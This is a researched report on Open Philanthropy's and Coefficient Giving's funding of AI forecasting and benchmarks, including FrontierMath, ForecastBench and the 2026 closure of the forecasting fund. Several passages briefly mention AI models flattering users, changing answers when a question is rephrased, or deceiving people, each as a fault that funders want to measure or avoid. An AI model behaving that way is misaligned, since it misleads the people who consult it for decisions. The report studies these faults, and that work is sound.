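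According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It also has the solutions, except those to a set of 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finalizing, for which OpenAI would see only the questions. A model's score on those 50 cannot come from training on the answers. Epoch AI could not name OpenAI publicly without its permission, which it gave only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, but Epoch AI told only those who asked, which it later called a mistake.

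The AI program's $70,000 grant for FrontierMath came about two months after the apology. According to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements*, the grant paid for a tournament to measure how well human mathematicians do on some of the problems, and for tests of whether the benchmark captures everything models can do. A human baseline makes the scores easier for everyone to interpret, and it also improves a benchmark whose core problems belong to OpenAI.

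The second dispute began in April 2025, when *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) introduced a company that would build simulated workplaces where AI agents could learn to do people's jobs. The three hoped to fully automate labor "as soon as possible". All had worked at Epoch AI, though Fortune reported that Barnett had already left. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development, called Besiroglu a traitor. In June, Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that Besiroglu and three other employees had left to create Mechanize.

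In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla replies to the critics. He concedes that many of Epoch AI's projects may help advance AI, but defends them because their main purpose is public understanding. Epoch AI takes no position on whether faster AI progress is good, and its staff disagree on the question. It also says that starting companies is not its purpose, and Sevilla points out that another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, left to start the safety organization Apollo Research. Epoch AI promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access to them and disclose who funds them. The promise did not cover the harder fourth tier of FrontierMath, which OpenAI had already commissioned.

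Sevilla's best argument is that public data on chips, data centers and training runs mostly helps people outside AI companies. By default, a few people inside the companies know how the technology is developing, while officials, journalists and outside researchers get a limited and delayed view. The argument is weaker for a benchmark that one developer owns, and less clear for research that developers commission. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told Epoch AI that the company used a method from the two organizations' joint work to understand its internal models, and that this supported "a wide variety of decision-making". He said the company was also trying to extend the method to forecast dangerous capabilities. The same method can serve both product development and safety, and nobody has measured which gains more.

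### A contest and a tournament

Forecasts may have changed the funder's views or its grants in two other cases. The first is the AI Worldviews Contest of 2023, which sought essays with new considerations that could influence Open Philanthropy's views on AI timelines and AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* lists six winning entries, which shared $225,000 from the AI focus area. The organization seems to have thought its views mattered for its grants, since it paid outsiders to challenge its assumptions. But the list does not show which views changed, if any.

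Berger and Oehlsen claimed in 2025 that a paper from such a contest had "strongly challenged our thinking at the time". They wrote that the top prize went to the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to improve forecasts. The institute is not among the six winners of the 2023 contest, so they either meant a different contest or misremembered. They did not say what Open Philanthropy did differently afterward.

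The second case involves the same institute and much more money. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and skilled general forecasters estimated the chances of disasters that could threaten humanity, including those caused by AI, and tried to persuade one another. The institute's chief executive, who founded it with Tetlock and others, described the effect on Open Philanthropy in a comment on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The participants expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years. But those benchmarks were not the reason people disagreed about the dangers of AI, so higher scores would not bring them closer together. The chief executive says this "partially inspired" a request for proposals for better benchmarks.

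Open Philanthropy published that request in November 2023, and it is still on Coefficient Giving's website. A footnote cites the tournament as an example of a debate that did not lead to agreement. Open Philanthropy's main complaint was that almost no benchmarks tried to measure how far AI agents can get with the difficult, open-ended tasks that most professions involve, and it asked for benchmarks that did.

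Cotra, who ran the request, told 80,000 Hours that it led to $25 million in grants, more than Epoch AI had received from the funder by the end of 2025. She called it by far the narrowest and most carefully justified technical request Open Philanthropy had made at that point. She mainly told applicants to make the tasks much more realistic and difficult, even if they thought the tasks were already hard enough.

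A companion request covered other kinds of evidence, such as randomized trials of whether AI makes people more productive and surveys of how they use it. Coefficient Giving said that experts disagreed about what AI systems would be able to do within a few years, and that the right approach to policy and safety depended on this. The companion request closed in May 2024 after about $2 million in grants, including funding for a panel of experts to forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects.

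The footnote shows that whoever wrote the request knew about the tournament. The claim that the tournament helped cause the request is weaker, because the chief executive was repeating what the institute had been told and was defending forecasting against a call to stop funding it. Cotra gives a reason that does not depend on the tournament, which is that nobody knew in 2023 how quickly AI agents would improve and she wanted early evidence. The request might well have happened anyway, and the tournament might only have strengthened the case for it.

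If the chief executive is right, the tournament's probabilities mattered less than the disagreement behind them. That disagreement showed that the available measurements could not settle the argument, so the funder paid for new ones. Cotra sees the same problem in debates about economic growth. Some people expect AI to raise annual growth by 0.3 percentage points, others expect growth of 1,000% a year, and years of argument have not led them to agree. She thinks carefully measuring whether AI is speeding up software development and AI research would be a step toward resolving the dispute.

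The benchmark grants drew the same objection as Epoch AI's work. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* points out that at least two of them went to professors who were developing AI agents. One was a grant of $1,045,620 to Princeton University for a benchmark of software engineering tasks, under a professor whose stated goal was to build intelligent agents. Cotra had anticipated this objection in a post on whether the two requests for proposals would accelerate AI capabilities, which is linked in the announcement, *Open Phil releases RFPs on LLM Benchmarks and Forecasting*. Open Philanthropy continued this work with a later request, Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*, which asked among other things for benchmarks of abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe.

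### Forecasting in the 2025 strategy

By 2025 the AI program's published strategy included this kind of work. Berger and Oehlsen divide the program's grantmaking into three parts: visibility, which means knowing what AI systems can do and where they are heading; safeguards, which are technical and political measures to prevent the worst outcomes; and capacity, which means trained people and effective institutions. The program funds visibility because AI companies cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do until they have built it. A dangerous ability, such as helping to design a biological weapon, might therefore be discovered only when millions of people are already using the model.

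Berger and Oehlsen's main example of visibility is testing advanced models for dangerous abilities and deceptive behavior. Their second list includes "frameworks for forecasting transformative AI timelines and takeoff speeds," research into how AI could cause a catastrophe, efforts to inform the public, and good journalism. They call all of this valuable but don't say how much of it they had funded.

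In 2016, Karnofsky used a forecast to argue that Open Philanthropy should make AI a priority. The 2025 strategy treats forecasts mainly as something to provide to companies, civil society and governments so that they can make better-informed decisions. It mentions that Metaculus users then put the median date for AGI at June 2033, as one sign of how quickly AI had advanced, but it does not base a budget or a choice between grants on that date. It says the program tests different approaches and adapts as it learns because experts still disagree about how fast AI will progress.

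## The separate forecasting program, 2024 to 2026

While the AI program was paying for forecasts of AI, Open Philanthropy moved its general forecasting grants out of Muehlhauser's AI governance team and into their own program. Benjamin Tereick joined in August 2023 to lead this work. He was an economist who had studied long-term forecasts and forecasts of catastrophic risk at Oxford, according to Coefficient Giving's *Benjamin Tereick*. Prieto, who had scored the staff's predictions about their own grants, joined him from Muehlhauser's team. They were the program's only staff in January 2024, and Tereick announced the program the following month.

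The program aimed to produce more good forecasts on questions that matter for high-stakes decisions and to get decision-makers to use them. It was open to projects on global health as well as catastrophic risks, although it belonged to the same part of the organization as the AI program. Tereick wrote at the launch that he was still uncertain which type of project was most promising and would probably fund several. His team also ran the internal system for staff predictions.

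By late 2025, Open Philanthropy counted 31 forecasting grants worth more than $44 million. A commenter on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* put the forecasting total for 2025 at $15.9 million, which would be less than 5% of what Open Philanthropy gave for AI safety that year.

### Grants that bore on AI

In February 2025, Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute a three-year grant of $10.08 million, nearly a quarter of the program's total. According to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute*, the money supports research on how to forecast existential risks, estimates of those risks and a search for early warning signs. The table shows this grant and others to the institute, Metaculus and Sage, which makes forecasting tools and runs AI Digest, a website about recent developments in AI.

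| Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Focus area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | General support | $10,080,000 | Forecasting |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Panel of AI experts | $1,071,000 | AI risk |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Project with forecasters who disagree about AI | $150,000 | Forecasting |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Benchmark of AI forecasting | $100,000 | AI risk |
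| Metaculus | Improvements to its platform | $2,750,000 | Forecasting |
| Metaculus | Tournaments between AI systems and people | $532,400 | AI risk |
| Sage | Forecasting software | $550,000 | Forecasting |
| Sage | Public explanations of AI for AI Digest | $550,000 | AI risk |
| Sage | Forecasting questions about AI in 2025 | $7,275 | Forecasting |

The forecasting program mostly funded these organizations' general operations, while the AI program mostly paid for particular projects. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus* describes the $2.75 million grant of April 2024 as support for the platform itself. Open Philanthropy notes that the tournaments came out of the AI program's call for better benchmarks. The smallest entry is an exception, because the forecasting program paid for questions about the rate of AI progress in 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Sage*. Much of what these groups learned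 about AI therefore depended on funding from both programs.

Open Philanthropy also gave the institute a $75,000 prize for its report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Berger and Oehlsen may have had this report in mind when they recalled a contest paper that had challenged their thinking.

### The panel of AI experts

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, is a recurring survey of forecasts about AI. It closely matches Open Philanthropy's description of the AI program's $1.07 million grant, which describes a panel of AI experts who would forecast AI's capabilities, adoption and economic effects. A second description, also by Open Philanthropy, mentions potentially harmful capabilities. LEAP also surveys superforecasters, the name given to the top performers in Tetlock's tournament. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports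 that the fifth round, published in February 2026, included a question to superforecasters about when AI would beat them on the institute's own benchmark.

The institute's chief executive, writing in the comments on *Forecasting is Way Overrated*, gave the economic effects of AI as an example of why such records are useful. Some researchers at Epoch AI think that leading economists are badly wrong about the near future, while others expect the economists to be roughly right. Governments may soon spend billions of dollars based on either view. If both groups state their forecasts now, policymakers can later check which to trust.

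Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that, in early results, most forecasters seem to be substantially underestimating progress in AI capabilities, with exceptions such as studies of how much AI helps people do a task. The evidence on AI's adoption, social effects and risks is less clear. The letter also says that new models have reached benchmarks much faster than most superforecasters or specialists predicted, although specialists have been more accurate than superforecasters over the last couple of years.

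A funder that had relied on the typical forecast would have planned for slower progress than occurred. The chief executive thinks this underestimation is worth documenting but would rather be able to say whose forecasts to trust, and the institute is using LEAP to look for the people with the best records on AI. Surprisingly few of the experts in the institute's studies expect the kind of transformation that leaders of AI companies talk about, so the studies cannot yet properly compare that view with more gradual ones. The institute plans to collect more forecasts from people who expect such a transformation.

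### ForecastBench

The institute also runs ForecastBench, which compares the forecasts of AI systems with those of people. The $100,000 grant in the table was probably for this benchmark. Open Philanthropy describes the funded work as a collaboration with the lab of Jacob Steinhardt, one of the advisors behind the 2016 estimate. An ordinary benchmark becomes less informative if its answers appear in a model's training data. Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench avoids this problem by asking about events that have not happened yet.

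Half of the questions are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, stock prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market" questions from prediction platforms, including Metaculus and Polymarket, where people have already given probabilities. Forecasters receive Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty, because the superforecasters and the newest models have answered entirely different questions.

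The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that superforecasters still led the best AI system by 0.017 points. The best AI score had improved by 0.015 in a year, from 0.117 for models of October 2024 to 0.102 for models of October 2025. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 1.1 years. The institute projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

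Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, Cassi's, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Comparing its accuracy with the superforecasters' gave a *p*-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least as large about 41% of the time. Cassi's system and one anonymous entry were also the first AI systems to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. AI had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May.

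The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. To compare them with those of today's models, it uses a statistical adjustment that it acknowledges becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts, when normally they discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but Tetlock's research found that teams do better. The firm also complains that many "market" questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, have little to do with the decisions its clients face.

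Its other main objection is that an AI system can do well on market questions by copying the market. In an earlier analysis by the institute, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. That figure is for an older model and doesn't show that Cassi's system does the same. Copying also can't explain the results on dataset questions, which don't come with a prediction market price. But those questions reward looking up data and calculating how often something has happened before, which suits AI systems especially well.

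Other comparisons favor people. Good Judgment cites Metaculus's quarterly competitions, where professional forecasters have beaten AI systems every time by a large margin, and a Financial Times test on US Federal Reserve decisions, where an AI system did only about as well as the market. AI has caught up with the superforecasters of 2024 on ForecastBench's questions, but it is not yet clear whether it can match a team of them working in their usual way on a client's question.

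### The last call for proposals

The program's last call for proposals was mainly about using AI to forecast, whereas LEAP's forecasts are about AI. Coefficient Giving's *[Closed] Request for Proposals* offered about $8 million to $10 million for applications received by February 6, 2026. Tereick and Prieto, its main authors, expected most funded projects to receive $100,000 to $1 million and last six months to two years.

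One part of the call covered AI that makes forecasts more accurate or more relevant. Projects could build systems that answer forecasting questions, explain the reasoning behind a probability, or break a vague question into measurable ones. The call defined relevance strictly. If a candidate's chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%, most people don't know what to do differently. A forecast of how much a particular carbon tax would reduce emissions is more useful because it connects an action to an outcome.

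The other part, on "sound reasoning", covered AI systems that people consult when they make important decisions in law, research and government. Tereick and Prieto expected AI companies to fix obvious mistakes, such as invented court cases, because customers notice them. They worried more about subtle errors that don't hurt sales, such as a model flattering its users or changing its answer when someone rephrases a question. They wanted research that measures these faults, and tools such as fact-checkers that help people reason. They were less sure of their plans for this part than for the first.

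They also addressed the worry that such grants could speed up AI development by producing training data or giving developers a new benchmark to compete on. They argued that the amounts were relatively modest, that the projects would apply models to particular tasks without fundamentally improving them, and that better calibration and transparency would reduce risk. They tried to exclude work that could make models better at deceiving people or acting on their own. Their answer is reasonable for most of the projects they listed, but weaker for training better AI forecasters, since predicting the consequences of actions is useful for almost any task. Developers were already working on forecasting in any case. xAI and Google DeepMind were among those responsible when AI matched superforecasters on ForecastBench a few months later. The call had suggested this might happen before 2030.

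### The closure

On February 25, 2026, less than three weeks after the deadline, Coefficient Giving wrote in a note added to the call that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund, as the program was then named. It would still evaluate the applications but expected to fund fewer projects than it had announced. The fund became inactive on March 30. Coefficient Giving says it continues to make "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

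Coefficient Giving gave no reason for the closure in either notice. Its chief executive discussed forecasts of AI at some length in the annual letter, dated March 12, but didn't mention the closure. The chief executive wrote that, now that Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith have left, the organization increasingly needs researchers who can turn outside work on AI strategy into plans for grants, and that rebuilding an AI research team may be a priority for 2026. Such a team would bring back something like the old worldview investigations, with a closer connection to grants.

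Some grantees lost their funding. In *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, Sempere (2026) told readers of his forecasting newsletter that a grant related to it would not be renewed.

Coefficient Giving's largest known commitment to AI forecasting since then is to Epoch AI, which the forecasting program never supported. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) announced a three-year, $68 million renewal, which Muehlhauser and Catherine Brewer recommended. The $22.7 million that Epoch AI lists for October 2026 is about a third of this, so it is probably the first year's payment. The renewal is larger than the forecasting program's total as of late 2025. But it pays mostly for data, benchmarks and research on the economics of AI, so it is weak evidence of how much Coefficient Giving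 still spends on judgmental forecasting.

### Does forecasting earn its funding?

A public argument about the value of forecasting followed in spring 2026. *Forecasting is Way Overrated* argues that funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without visibly improving any important decision. By contrast, the post argues, other causes had results to show, such as hens out of cages or deaths from malaria prevented. It accepts that a funder can justify a long shot by its potential payoff, but says the funder must stop if the payoff doesn't come. Its author had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold for about a year, and so had something to gain from forecasting's good reputation.

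The author compares forecasting to cryptocurrency because enthusiasts of both go looking for problems their tool might solve. The author argues that if forecasts were really useful, funders would mostly pay people to answer important questions, but most of the money has gone to platforms and tools. The author suspects that forecasting kept its funding because it is fun and had become part of the movement's culture. The $100 million is a rough figure. The post also said that the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, had received millions. A member of the group replied that it had not, and the author agreed to correct this.

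The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, the program's largest grantee, shares many of these concerns but thinks forecasting has had more influence than outsiders can see. The institute says it has informed AI companies' policies on which safeguards they need as their models become more capable. It has also advised senior US national security officials and done research that Coefficient Giving commissioned to inform its own grants. Most of the details are confidential, and the public evidence is mostly citations, for example in the International AI Safety Report and in reports by RAND, a policy research organization.

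These citations show that people read the forecasts, but not that the forecasts led to a better decision, which is what the author asked for. Outsiders cannot assess the confidential examples, though a funder could ask to see them. The chief executive argues that the fair comparison is with think tanks and data providers such as Epoch AI, whose benefits are also spread widely and hard to measure. This is a good reason not to expect results as easy to count as malaria deaths, but it doesn't show that forecasting is worth its cost. The chief executive admits to "genuine uncertainty" about whether it will have enough impact in future. One reason for optimism is that AI may make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper and let officials ask exactly the question they care about.

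Part of the disagreement is about what counts as forecasting. One commenter asked why the author had left out Cotra's work and *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, since both had clearly changed the debate. Another said AI timelines had influenced priorities in AI safety, but conceded that a few reports and expert opinions might have mattered more than prediction markets. Including this work makes forecasting look more valuable, but it does less to justify the separate program, because Cotra's reports came from the AI side of Open Philanthropy. Judgmental forecasts also seem to have had little influence on more recent changes of mind there. In September 2026, the head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grants said their personal timelines had shortened largely because of progress in AI capabilities, the rise of coding agents, AI companies' revenue and daily use of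 AI.

Others thought that funders had supported the wrong kind of forecasting. The Swift Centre's member wanted less money for platforms and research and more for work with decision-makers. An employee of Founders Pledge, which has also made forecasting grants, doubted that any important institution would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%. This commenter thought forecasting helps an institution mainly by making it ask precise questions and bring its disagreements into the open. If so, further gains in accuracy matter little, and funders should pay for forecasting teams inside institutions. Sempere sees a similar weakness in prediction markets, which he thinks have always been hard to connect to real decisions.

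One commenter welcomed the fund's closure because forecasting grants would presumably have to meet the same standards as other grants from whichever fund paid for them. The AI program had already worked this way when it funded the Metaculus tournaments and the institute's benchmark through its general call for benchmarks. An AI fund can judge whether a forecast would help reduce risks from AI, which is easier than judging whether it improves decisions in general. But a method that helps several causes a little may go unfunded because it helps no single cause enough. The post's author had no preference about which fund made the grants, and still expected Coefficient Giving to spend at least $5 million on forecasting in 2026 or 2027.
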